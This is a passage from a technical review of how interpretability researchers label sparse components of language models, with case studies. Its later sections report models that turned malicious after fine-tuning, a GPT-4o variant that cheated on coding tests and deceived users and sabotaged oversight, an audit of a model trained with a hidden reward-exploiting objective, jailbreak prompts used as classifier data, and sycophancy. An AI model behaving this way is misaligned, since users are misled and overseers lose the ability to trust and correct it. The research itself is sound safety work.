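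A subcomponent's responses and its importance may also need different labels. One subcomponent in the model's second attention layer responds strongly to most linking verbs, such as "is", "seems" and "remain". It affects attention by interacting with other subcomponents that respond to "it", "there" and "here", so it is usually important only when one of these words comes earlier, as in "there is a problem", and not after "she" or "they". The label "linking verbs" would describe its responses but miss that it is used mainly in phrases such as "there is" and "it is". Similarly, a subcomponent could respond to every harmful request but be important only when the model refuses.

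A further problem is that a rank-one subcomponent can have opposite effects on different inputs. It adds a multiple of its output direction u when v·x is positive and subtracts one when v·x is negative. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some subcomponents did two unrelated jobs, one for strongly positive inputs and one for strongly negative ones. A single label would then describe at most one of those jobs. An analyst can check for this by sorting a subcomponent's examples by the sign of v·x and labelling the two groups separately. If the labels have nothing in common, the frequency term has failed to separate two mechanisms.

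### More capacity without more pieces

SAE latents often split into narrower ones when the dictionary grows. Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether subcomponents do the same by running VPD at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times its original capacity. Each time, about 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents were active at least once per million tokens, and accuracy and sparsity stayed about the same. With transcoders, the number of live latents grew almost in proportion to the dictionary, from about 4,000 to about 32,000.

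The masks discourage splitting one mechanism into several copies. Suppose the model has one mechanism uvᵀ and a decomposition contains three copies of it, each marked as important in a different context. The copies add up to 3uvᵀ, so Δ has to be −2uvᵀ to restore the original matrix. In a context where only one copy is important, that copy stays on, while the other two can contribute anything from 0 to 2uvᵀ and Δ anything from −2uvᵀ to 0, so the masked model can contain anything from −uvᵀ to 3uvᵀ. Most of these amounts would change the output, so the reconstruction terms penalise the copies.

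This is an advantage over SAEs for the unit claim, because a label is less likely to depend on the capacity the analyst chose. But a constant number of live subcomponents doesn't show that the same ones appear in every run. Matching the subcomponents uvᵀ across random seeds would test that, as Paulo and Belrose did for SAE latents.

VPD also reconstructed the model better than transcoders at the same sparsity when each method used its standard training objective. That comparison favours VPD because it is trained on the model's final output, while transcoders are trained to reproduce the outputs of individual layers. With matched objectives, VPD no longer had a consistent lead, although its performance varied less when tested on an objective it hadn't been trained for.

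### Six subcomponents for a pronoun

Sparse methods often explain a behaviour by listing a few components that suffice to produce it. Bushnaq and colleagues show that such a list can be misleading. Their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". They searched for the fewest subcomponents that would keep this prediction, and found that six were enough to raise its probability to 0.895.

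The six subcomponents have a convincing interpretation. Four carry information associated with women from "princess" to the next word, and two respond to verbs and make a pronoun more likely. But the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005 when an adversary could choose masks that partly restored the other subcomponents. A search that accounted for such masks kept 150 subcomponents, and these still gave "her" a probability of only 0.443 under adversarial masks.

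The six subcomponents are enough to produce the right word, "her", when all the others are off. They are also enough when random masks partly restore the others, which gives "her" a probability of 0.969. Only adversarial masks reveal that the six are not the whole explanation. In the full model, other subcomponents favour other words, and the model needs still more subcomponents to counteract them. The six also did the task better than the full model, which is a warning sign in any explanation of what the model does. Six "refusal" subcomponents found this way could produce refusals by themselves and still be a small part of how the model decides to refuse.

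### Editing one subcomponent

The most direct test of a label on a subcomponent is to predict what an edit will do. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the third layer that were active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly ever on a colon elsewhere. They took one of them and replaced its output direction with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The new matrix was

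W′ = W − (u + α·u_o/‖u_o‖)vᵀ,

where u_o is the direction the model uses to output "o" and α sets the strength. The minus sign in front of u_o is there because v·x is negative at the start of emoticons.

The edit had the intended effect and changed little elsewhere. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained low-rank adapters to do the same thing. An adapter trained on 10 examples changed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did, but changed unrelated text more. One trained on 947 examples did better on both. They call the task "cherry picked" because they chose it after seeing that the model had a few subcomponents for emoticons only.

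The edit kept the subcomponent's input direction, v, and discarded its original output direction. The result therefore supports the label's claim that v picks out emoticons quite specifically, but it doesn't show what the subcomponent did with emoticons before the edit. It also doesn't show how many emoticons the subcomponent detects, because the researchers measured success at the positions where the subcomponent was important, so an emoticon it missed would not have counted as a failure.

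The adapters' training examples came from the same positions, so the adapters depended on the decomposition to find emoticons. The comparison therefore measures which method edits better once the examples are known. For a behaviour with a good output detector, such as refusal, examples are easy to collect, and an adapter would be a strong baseline.

### From training documents to gradient atoms

Gradient atoms describe the effect of training data. Rosser fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B on 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses, using a low-rank adapter with 2.2 million trainable parameters in 136 small matrices. The procedure then has five steps:

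1. Compute the gradient of the loss on each document with respect to the adapter's parameters.
2. For each of the 136 matrices, keep the gradient's coordinates along the 50 directions of highest estimated curvature, and divide each by √(λ + ε), where λ is the curvature and ε is a small constant. This leaves 6,800 numbers per document.
3. Rescale every gradient to length 1 and learn a dictionary of 500 atoms, so that a few atoms approximate each gradient.
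4. Take the 20 documents on which an atom is most active and average the cosines between their original gradients. This is the atom's coherence.
5. Convert the atom back into a change v to the adapter's parameters, and run the model with θ + αv or θ − αv, where θ are the trained values.

Dividing by the curvature is a form of whitening. Rosser argues that without it, the few directions in which a small weight change affects the loss most would dominate the dictionary.

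The sparsity penalty strongly affects how many documents each atom is active on. At Rosser's chosen setting, a typical atom was active on about 100 documents, which works out to roughly ten active atoms per document. With a penalty ten times smaller, a typical atom was active on about half of all documents, and with one ten times larger, no atom was active on any.

Of the 500 atoms, 5 had a coherence above 0.5 and 457 were below 0.1. Rosser regards most of the dictionary as noise or overly broad mixtures. The top five scored between 0.614 and 0.725 and corresponded, in descending order, to short factual answers, grammar corrections, yes/no questions, simple arithmetic and sorting into several categories. Work by Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan, which Rosser cites, independently supports the premise that similar gradients indicate similar tasks. In that work, clusters of gradients recovered known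 groups of training examples with an F1 of 98.7%.

### What coherence measures

An atom's coherence is measured on documents chosen using the atom itself, so a high score is partly a result of selection. If all directions mattered equally, selection alone couldn't make unrelated gradients look this similar, because in 6,800 dimensions the 20 of 5,000 random gradients closest to a random direction would have an average cosine of only about 0.001 with one another. But the score uses the original gradients, in which a few high-curvature directions count for much more, so documents could have high coherence because they share a format that affects those directions. Rescaling the adapter's two factors would also change these cosines without changing the model.

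The score also leaves out most of the documents on which an atom is active. The arithmetic atom was active on 124 documents, but only the top 20 counted towards its coherence. Rosser wrote the labels after reading the same 20, so neither the score nor the label reflects weak activity. A better test would apply the atoms to new documents, have people classify those documents without seeing the atoms' activity, and compare the coherence of each atom's selected documents with that of random groups of 20.

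Rosser concludes that atoms represent types of task rather than topics, because they group documents by how the model responds. The labels also suggest that answer length matters. There are atoms for short factual answers, single-entity answers, short phrases, concise direct answers, short inspirational responses and single-word extraction. An "arithmetic" atom might therefore be coherent partly because its answers are single numbers. Testing it on arithmetic problems with long written solutions, and on other questions with numerical answers, could show whether it reflects arithmetic or the form of the answer.

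### Steering with atoms

Rosser steered with five atoms at five strengths in both directions. Each behaviour was tested on 100 questions, about 60 that invited the behaviour and 40 neutral ones. The detectors matched surface patterns, such as "Yes" at the start of the first line or a fenced block of code. The table gives the highest and lowest rates across the ten settings.

| Atom's label | Coherence | Unsteered | Highest | Lowest |
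|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no classification | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code generation | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Systematic refusal | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

With 100 questions, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Choosing the best of ten settings also biases the result upward, by about 8 points on average if the settings had no effect and their results varied independently. The real bias is probably smaller because every setting used the same questions. Even so, the increases of 5 points for refusal and 1 point for numbered lists are no evidence of an effect, and the changes for code are uncertain. The drops from 50% to 0% and the rise for bulleted lists are far too large to be noise.

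Suppression reduced code generation only to 28%, two-thirds of its unsteered rate, although the discussion states that all five atoms suppress their behaviour to near zero. Rosser suggests that suppression is easier because it only has to disrupt one pathway. A less interesting explanation is that any large change to the weights disrupts specific formats. At high strengths, the "yes/no" atom made the model incoherent, which would by itself make responses beginning with "Yes" rare.

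Comparison with random directions of matched size would help separate these explanations, but Rosser reports no such test. The random weight perturbations should have the same length as the originals in each of the 136 matrices, or the same average effect on the model's predictions for unrelated text. The strongest result is the increase in bulleted lists, because random damage is unlikely to produce well-formed bullets in 94% of answers. The effect is also indiscriminate, since if about 60 questions invited a list, at least 34 of the roughly 40 neutral ones must have received bullets too.

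Coherence did not predict how well an atom steered. The "bulleted lists" atom had the largest increase and a coherence of 0.103, while the much more coherent "yes/no" atom gained only 12 points. With five atoms this is only an indication, but it means that high coherence can't replace testing an atom by intervention.

### The "refusal" atom

The two atoms with this label come from documents in which the response asks for missing input. One was active on 57 documents and the other, which Rosser used for steering, on 47. The detector looked for requests for clarification, so the drop to 0% is no evidence on whether the same change to the weights affects refusals of harmful requests.

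Even the label for the atom linked to requests for clarification may be wrong, since Rosser suspects that the atom captures an axis from terse to verbose. The many atoms for short answers are consistent with this. A change that shortens every answer would also remove requests for clarification.

To test whether the atom is about terseness or missing input, a researcher could steer with it on complete instructions that call for long or short answers. If the length of these answers changes as much as the number of clarification requests does, "terse versus verbose" is the better label. If it hardly changes, the atom is about missing input. Measuring length directly would also help, because a detector that counts only one phrase gives the same result whether the model has stopped asking for clarification or stopped writing sentences altogether.

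An atom also differs from a part of the model. The gradients come from the fine-tuned model, so they show how its weights would change if training on those documents continued. An "arithmetic" atom is therefore a way to change the weights so that the model gets better at the arithmetic documents, and the weights that already do arithmetic could lie elsewhere.

### How attention heads respond to data

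Susceptibilities also relate weights to data, but measure the response of whole attention heads. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compares the method to shining light on a molecule to learn about its structure. A slight increase in how often a particular token y follows a particular context x in the training data corresponds to light at one frequency.

Retraining the model for every such change would be far too expensive. The method instead samples many sets of weights w near the trained ones, favouring those with low loss. The susceptibility of attention head C to the token is

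χ_C(x, y) = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ_xy(w) − L(w)],

where φ_C is the rise in the overall loss when only the weights of C change, ℓ_xy is the loss on this token and L is the average loss. Suppose that changes to a head which raise the overall loss tend to raise the loss on this token by even more. The covariance is then positive and the susceptibility negative. More examples of y after x would make those changes costlier, so the head would have less freedom to vary. Each token in its context gets one such number per head, and together these form its susceptibility vector.

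Gordon and colleagues explain the vectors in terms of modes, which are patterns in the text itself. Imagine a matrix with a column for every context and a row for every possible next token, filled with the true probabilities. Its singular value decomposition pairs patterns of contexts with patterns of continuations. In their simplest example, a sentence that ends in a full stop can continue with a capitalised word or a new line. One mode is the average of the two continuations, and the other is the contrast between them. The susceptibility vector of a token is then

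χ(x, y) = Σ s_αβ(x, y) χ_αβ − χ̄.

The sum runs over pairs of a context pattern α and a continuation pattern β. s_αβ measures how far the pair accounts for y following x, and depends only on the text. χ_αβ is the model's response to that pair, and χ̄ is a constant. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar vectors.

Two tokens with similar vectors don't necessarily reflect the same mode. Their vectors can also be similar because the model has not learned the pattern that distinguishes them. The true probabilities of real text are unknown, so nobody can compute its modes, and the link between a cluster of vectors and a mode is a hypothesis.

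### Clusters and what they match

Gordon and colleagues used Pythia-14M, a very small language model, to calculate vectors for 780,000 tokens in context. They connected each token to its nearest neighbours and found 510 clusters by looking for groups with low conductance, which is roughly the share of a group's connections that lead out of it. The asterisk falls into different clusters when it means multiplication and when it marks italics. "Will", "must", "should" and "would" are in the same cluster.

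Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the labels, and the researchers reviewed them. They judged that a single theme described more than 90% of the examples in most of 30 randomly sampled clusters. This is evidence of specificity, but it doesn't show how many of the tokens that fit a theme are outside its cluster.

Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a matching SAE latent in the larger Pythia-70M. A latent matched if it was unusually active on a cluster's tokens and not on those of other clusters. Gordon and colleagues caution against reading too much into the percentage, because several latents are active on each token, while every token belongs to at most one cluster. Agreement between such different methods is still encouraging, but many of the clusters contain a single token in a certain role, such as the exponent "2". SAEs trained on random networks also find latents for single tokens, so a match with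 such a cluster is weak evidence of learned structure. A match would be stronger evidence if the cluster joined different tokens or separated uses of the same one.

The clusters also persisted in larger Pythia models. When Gordon and colleagues recalculated the vectors with models of 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the original clusters had conductances clearly below 1, compared with about 1 for random sets of tokens. Random occurrences of the same tokens would be a stricter baseline, because a set of only full stops may have low conductance whatever their function. Clustering the larger models' vectors directly gave fewer clusters (241 to 358).

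Sampling quality is a separate concern. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) examines it in Pythia-1B by studying estimates of the local learning coefficient λ, which measures how tightly the data constrain the weights. The volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε approaches 0. For example, if the loss is (a + b)² for two weights a and b, changing them by equal and opposite amounts leaves the loss the same, so λ is ½, whereas it would be 1 if the data fixed both weights.

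Ji and colleagues found that the standard sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. With a setting strict enough to preserve the predictions, the samples depended on the method's starting assumptions instead of the data. They didn't test susceptibilities, but these depend on the same kind of sampling. The vectors from the largest Pythia models may therefore not describe the parameter space immediately around the trained model.

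They also compared the geometry with interventions on a known circuit for matching brackets. Between successive stages of training, changes in the curvature of the loss around a head or other part correlated with changes in the effect of removing it (median rank correlation 0.51). Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so it is weaker evidence of what each part does.

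All the clusters concern the next token in ordinary text. A behaviour such as declining a request spans many tokens and can begin in many ways, so it would probably appear as a set of linked clusters. Gordon and colleagues describe such a set for web pages, with separate clusters for the opening bracket of a tag, its name, its attributes and the closing tag.

### Testing a data pattern by retraining

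If a label correctly names the pattern in the data that leads a model to develop some structure, changing how often the pattern occurs should change the structure. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, turned this into a procedure. Let μ be a list of measurements of the model's structure and h a list of weights on the training examples. The matrix χ of susceptibilities predicts the effect of a small change in the data, and its pseudoinverse χ⁺ gives the smallest change in the data for a desired effect:

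dμ = χ dh,  so  dh = χ⁺ dμ_target.

In a two-layer model with 3 million parameters, Wang and Murfet targeted the induction circuit, which continues repeated text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. The second principal component of the susceptibilities had linked this circuit to tokens that complete a repeated pair. They retrained the model with these tokens given zero, one, two or four times their usual weight, with four random seeds per setting. The circuit almost entirely failed to form at zero weight. It formed earlier at double and quadruple weight, and the models trained at quadruple weight often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

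This supports the label, although a model would be unlikely to learn to continue repeated text when those continuations didn't count. The faster growth at higher weights is more informative. Selecting repeated pairs with a simple text search would show how much the susceptibilities add. Wang and Murfet also note that the component contrasts repeated pairs with word endings, so "induction" describes only one end of it.

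Their other experiment is a harder test, because two algorithms produce the same behaviour on the training data. Small transformers learned to classify strings of brackets as correct or incorrect. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. The two methods give different answers only on the omitted strings, which a model accepts if it counts and rejects if it checks the nesting.

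In theory, training should favour the solution with the lower λ when solutions have equal loss. Wang and Murfet measured which training examples would raise λ for each solution, then examined and described the examples whose effects differed most between solutions. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end, and should make nesting harder. "Almost equal" strings have nearly the same number of each bracket, and should make counting harder. They then generated new strings of each type and trained 100 models on each version of the data.

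| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings | Effect on λ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | – |
| With added "almost nested" strings | 0.004 | Rose for nesting and hardly changed for counting, as predicted |
| With added "almost equal" strings | 0.497 | Fell for both and most for nesting, although the researchers expected a rise for counting |

Because the new strings came from written descriptions, this tests the labels as well as the measurements. A wrong description would probably have produced strings with no such effect. Behaviour shifted in the predicted direction both times, but the explanation was right only once, because the "almost equal" strings made nesting easier instead of making counting harder. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data was too large for a prediction that assumes tiny changes.

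The same kind of test would suit gradient atoms. If the "refusal" atom reflects what the model learned from its 47 documents, fine-tuning again without them should reduce requests for missing input by more than leaving out 47 random documents would. The adapter is small, so this would take far less compute than retraining a whole model. Documents with equally short responses would be a better comparison than random ones, because they would also test the terse-to-verbose interpretation.

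### The same word for different things

If all three methods return something labelled "refusal" for the same model, the labels could all be accurate and still refer to different things.

| What the method returns | What "refusal" would refer to | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A parameter subcomponent | A part of the existing weights that the model needs when it refuses | Removing the part leaves refusals unchanged, or the part is equally important in other responses |
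| A gradient atom | A change to the weights that further training on certain refusals would cause | New documents with refusals don't have gradients along the atom, or steering changes length or style in general |
| A cluster of susceptibility vectors | A set of tokens to which the attention heads respond in a similar way | The tokens share their wording with texts that aren't refusals, or giving them more weight in training doesn't affect refusals |

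Subcomponents and atoms can be compared directly because both are in parameter space. If an atom changes a weight matrix by ΔW, its overlap with the subcomponent uvᵀ is uᵀΔWv. A large value, relative to other atoms of the same size, would mean that training on the atom's documents strengthens or weakens a part that the model already uses. A small value would suggest that training adds something new or works through other parts. A cluster has no direction of its own in parameter space, so we have to check whether its tokens are the ones on which the subcomponent is important.

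## Case studies of behaviours in trained language models

A few studies have used several kinds of evidence to tie unsupervised components to a whole behaviour. They cover malicious answers, self-checking during reasoning, a planted hidden objective, harmful requests, and agreeing with users to please them. Four questions help to compare the studies. Did the researchers define the behaviour without using the component? Did they choose the component before or after seeing its effect? Did it predict the behaviour in cases that weren't used to choose it? Did a simpler method that uses labelled examples do as well?

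### Persona latents in GPT-4o

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts, a definition that does not depend on any latent. A language model graded the answers to 44 prompts, and the researchers read a sample of high-scoring answers from each model they called misaligned.

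They then searched an SAE with 2.1 million latents, which they had trained on the base model's activations. For each latent i, they computed

Δᵢ = f̄ᵢ(after) − f̄ᵢ(before),

where f̄ᵢ is the latent's average activation on the evaluation prompts, before or after fine-tuning. They averaged Δᵢ over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 latents with the largest increases. Next they steered the original GPT-4o with each of these at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers. Finally, they set each latent's strength as high as possible without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent, and selected the ten with the strongest effect.

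The researchers therefore chose the latents after seeing their effects. Since they searched for latents that cause misaligned answers, it is weak evidence by itself that the selected ones do so. Steering in the opposite direction reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, which is stronger evidence because the search had ranked latents mainly by their effect on the original model.

The most effective latent was number 10 (its rank by Δᵢ), which Wang and colleagues labelled "toxic persona". In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and amplifying it makes GPT-4o answer like a comic villain. To test whether the latent tracks a character rather than harmful content in general, Wang and colleagues compared its activation on 15,000 jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training, and 15,000 ordinary instructions. Another model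 judged which jailbreaks told the assistant to adopt a transgressive persona. The latent's peak activation was higher on a persona jailbreak than on an ordinary instruction 96% of the time, and higher than on another kind of jailbreak 93% of the time. The second comparison is better evidence that the latent tracks a persona, because both groups are jailbreaks.

The effects of some of the other nine latents can't be predicted from their labels. For example, amplifying any of the latents labelled "understatement", "first person narrative" or "miscellaneous fiction" makes the model malicious. The latents also differ in their effects. Latent 10 increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a "sarcasm/satire" latent did increase factual errors. "Misalignment" therefore covers several behaviours, and no single latent matches all of them.

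### What the persona latents predicted

Wang and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of good and bad data. Misaligned answers appeared when about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but latent 10 was already more active at 5%. This makes the latent useful for spotting bad training data. It is less clear whether it gives early warning of misalignment in the model, since the models trained on 5% bad data scored zero for misalignment. Their higher activation could be a false alarm, or the 44 prompts could have missed some misalignment. A version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tests supports the second possibility. It also scored zero and had higher latent 10 activation than a comparison model, but in separate tests it deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often.

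Some models fine-tuned on human-written data had moderate to high misalignment scores although latent 10 was not very active. Wang and colleagues argue that this is probably a different phenomenon from emergent misalignment, because the misaligned answers came with incoherent ones and harmless data had nearly the same effect as bad data. They also cite the latent's low activity, but that reason is circular if we are testing whether latent 10 is active in every emergently misaligned model, because it would rule out any counterexample. The other two reasons don't depend on the latent, so excluding these models may still be right. But the finding that latent 10 perfectly separates misaligned models from aligned ones doesn't extend to them.

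The original search used prompts known to elicit the behaviour. When the researchers ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, latent 10 came 58th and three sarcasm latents came 45th, 47th and 73rd. Four others came between 316th and 795th, and two were not in the top 1,000. An auditor who didn't know what was wrong could therefore have found the main latents by reading fewer than 100 labels. To test their effects, the auditor would still have needed some idea of which behaviour to measure.

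A further experiment suggests why training activates the latent. Steering the original GPT-4o with latent 10 lowered its loss on every dataset of wrong advice and raised it on almost every dataset of correct advice. Fine-tuning on wrong advice therefore favours activating this direction, even if nothing else in the model changes. This result is good evidence because the search did not select latents for their effect on loss.

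A supervised method can also find such a direction. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction from aligned and misaligned answers. Adding it made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made several misaligned models more aligned. The OpenAI team says SAEs helped it make progress faster than simpler methods did, but reports no measured comparison. The clearer advantage of the SAE is that each latent came with examples from ordinary text, which suggested a character as the explanation.

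Two later studies choose the components differently. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field, so that changes due to the field cancel out. It takes the 200 latents with the largest increases in each field, then selects among them by hand using their written explanations. If the selection favours labels that sound like personas, the list can't be evidence that personas are the mechanism. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) instead extracts a persona subspace before any misaligned model exists, and compares its effects with those of random subspaces of the same rank. Because the subspace is chosen first, measuring its later effect tests a prediction. In the OpenAI study, by contrast, the researchers needed misaligned models to pick out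 the direction, although it was already in the dictionary.

### Reflection in reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long series of steps before answering, and some steps check or abandon earlier ones. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for components behind these behaviours in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open model. They split its solutions to 500 maths problems into steps and trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on the activation at the delimiter that ends each step.

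GPT-5 then labelled each step as reflection (checking earlier work), backtracking (switching to another approach) or other. The researchers took the latents most active on reflection, removed those also strongly active on other behaviours, and averaged the directions of the rest. Choosing the "reflection" vector therefore required labels, even though training the SAE did not. The researchers could have used the same labels to compute a difference-of-means direction, the natural baseline for controlling reflection.

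The definition of the behaviour is independent of the SAE but close to a list of phrases. Any two annotation methods agreed on more than 85% of steps, even when one was a search for keywords such as "wait", "make sure" and "another approach". These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement, which is high if most steps are labelled "other".

Steering worked in both directions and on subjects that the SAE had not been trained on. The table shows the number of steps of each kind.

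| Questions | Behaviour | Suppressed | Unsteered | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (competition maths) | Reflection | 73.6 | 90.5 | 131.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Reflection | 45.4 | 53.2 | 62.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Backtracking | 6.5 | 11.8 | 20.3 |
| KnowLogic (logic) | Reflection | 26.0 | 35.6 | 51.0 |
| KnowLogic (logic) | Backtracking | 2.3 | 5.4 | 9.4 |

On AIME25, suppression removed the activation's entire component along the reflection vector, yet 81% of the reflection steps remained. Most reflection therefore doesn't depend on this component where the researchers intervened. They counted reflection steps, so a change that shortens every solution would also lower the count.

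Zhang and colleagues changed the activation after the model's final layer, at the last token of each step. The model only converts this activation into scores for the next token, so the intervention can directly affect only the first token of the next step. A model that has just written "Wait" will probably go on to check its work, so the vector could increase reflection just by making "Wait" more likely, without representing reflection itself. Directly raising or lowering the scores of "Wait" and similar openings would test this without an SAE.

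Sparse training could also favour such a verbal cue. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) models an activation during reasoning as

h = a·v₁ + b·g,

where v₁ is a stable cue and g is random variation spread evenly over k − 1 other directions. Suppose that a = 1, b = 2 and k = 101. The variation then has four times the squared length of the cue on average, but its typical size along any one direction is only 2/√100 = 0.2. A latent that ignores values below 0.5 would always detect the cue, while a latent for any one of the other directions would be active less than 1% of the time.

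Zhang and colleagues also present a "confidence" vector as a behaviour discovered without human labels. They searched for latents whose directions, when added to the activation, made the model's next-token probabilities less spread out (lower in entropy). The resulting vector reduced reflection steps on AIME25 from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9, while correct answers fell from seven to six out of 30. At the strengths tested, the "reflection" vector never brought reflection steps below 58.6. The researchers themselves chose low entropy as the target, and the SAE provided directions that achieve it. Optimising a single unrestricted vector for the same target would show how much the SAE contributed.

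In a further comparison, steering with three confidence vectors improved accuracy by up to 4.66 percentage points over other methods. The comparison does not test the vectors' labels, because the method fits the vectors' strengths to each problem and the results measure accuracy and length.

The number of behaviours found can depend on the analyst. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses SAEs with only 5 to 50 latents to sort sentences into types of reasoning. The researchers set the dictionary size to the number of mechanisms they expect, so finding 20 types with 20 latents is not evidence that the model has 20 mechanisms.

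### An audit for a planted objective

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, so they knew which behaviour investigators should find. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three identified it, and the fourth, which had no access to the weights or the training data, did not. Wang and colleagues note that some teams used SAEs to identify the unknown behaviour and trace it to the training data.

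This design provides better evidence on the first two questions than the other cases do, because the organisers had defined the behaviour independently and the teams had to choose latents without knowing which behaviour they were looking for. It provides less evidence about what the SAEs added, because the successful teams also used the training data and tests of the model's behaviour. Measuring that would require comparing teams with and without SAEs that had the same access to everything else. A planted objective may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident, since the data used to plant it can contain explicit descriptions of it.

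Wang and colleagues say their study had similar advantages. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, could elicit and grade it easily, and were comparing a model before and after brief training on narrow data. After long and varied training, many more latents would change, and an SAE trained on the original model might no longer fit the new one.

### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind, tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a task with an independent measure of success. A prompt counts as harmful whether or not the model refuses it, so the task concerns the request and not the model's behaviour. For the final test, they used collections of prompts and jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They also included harmless prompts that look harmful, such as an instruction to list synonyms for the words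 in a dangerous request.

They found that a linear classifier on the full activations did better on these unfamiliar prompts than classifiers using SAE latents. They had expected the opposite, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. The linear classifier was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts, with an area under the ROC curve above 0.999. The best single latent couldn't fit the training data. A classifier using about 20 latents could, and it worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on conversations closed about half of the gap.

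Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstructions had lost information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. On familiar kinds, a linear classifier trained on the reconstructions scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations, but on unfamiliar kinds it scored 0.048 lower. Smith and colleagues also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's own features, that the SAE may have failed to learn those features, or that it may represent accidental patterns just as clearly as real signs of harm. Their results don't distinguish between these explanations, but no latent in these SAEs matched the concept well enough to replace a direction learned from labels.

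Other concepts gave similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of classifier on 113 tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players or the mood of a tweet. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) summarise the results in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, writing that the SAE classifiers had no advantage when data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled. Kantamneni and colleagues report that SAEs were sometimes better on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of simpler classifiers did not consistently improve performance. According to an informal account of the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

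These findings, together with failures elsewhere, led Google DeepMind's team to give SAE research a lower priority. The comparison shows that a latent that detects only one type of harmful request is not the best available measure of the general concept, but its label can still be accurate.

### Discovering a concept and using a known one

Peng and colleagues reply that the negative results all involve concepts that researchers had specified in advance. The same is true of *AxBench*, where SAEs steered less well than prompting. If the concept is known, people can collect labelled examples or ask for it in a prompt. SAEs may be more useful for finding unknown concepts, such as the properties of a headline that predict how many people will click on it. An unknown concept could be as ordinary as "surprise", as long as nobody could have named it beforehand.

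The persona latents fit this description well. The researchers knew that the model had become malicious but not why advice on cars had that effect, and the latents suggested a hypothesis. Similarly, Smith and colleagues found that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was active on question marks, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected the data and doubt that they would have noticed the problem with linear classifiers alone.

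Researchers also disagree about whether SAEs are needed to discover such flaws. Kantamneni and colleagues identified accidental patterns and poor labels with simpler methods, such as training a linear classifier and reading the ordinary texts it scores highest. Peng and colleagues are right that a method can be poor at detecting a known concept and still be good at suggesting new ones, but showing that a method is good at suggesting concepts requires comparing it with other ways of generating suggestions. The comparison could measure how many suggestions an analyst has to read before finding a true one, and how many false ones look equally plausible. It could include gradient-based methods such as Rosser's, as well as reading a sample of the data.

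Once researchers have labelled the concept that an SAE latent seems to represent, they can collect new examples of it, train a supervised direction on them and compare that direction with the latent. If the supervised direction works better, the latent is not the best match for the behaviour, though researchers may still have discovered the behaviour through the SAE.

### A chart of repetition and sycophancy

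Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, combine principal components with supervised checks. In 23 open models, they studied repetition, where a model gets stuck in a loop, and sycophancy, where it conforms to what the user believes or prefers. They first trained a classifier to predict each behaviour from the activations of individual neurons, with a penalty that made it use only a few of them. This selected 20–61 neurons per model for repetition and 42–101 for sycophancy. They then ran PCA on the selected neurons and called the leading components a behavioural chart.

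High variance doesn't guarantee a connection with the behaviour, so they compared the chart with two supervised directions. One consists of the classifier's own weights. The other is the Fisher direction,

v ∝ Σ_w⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

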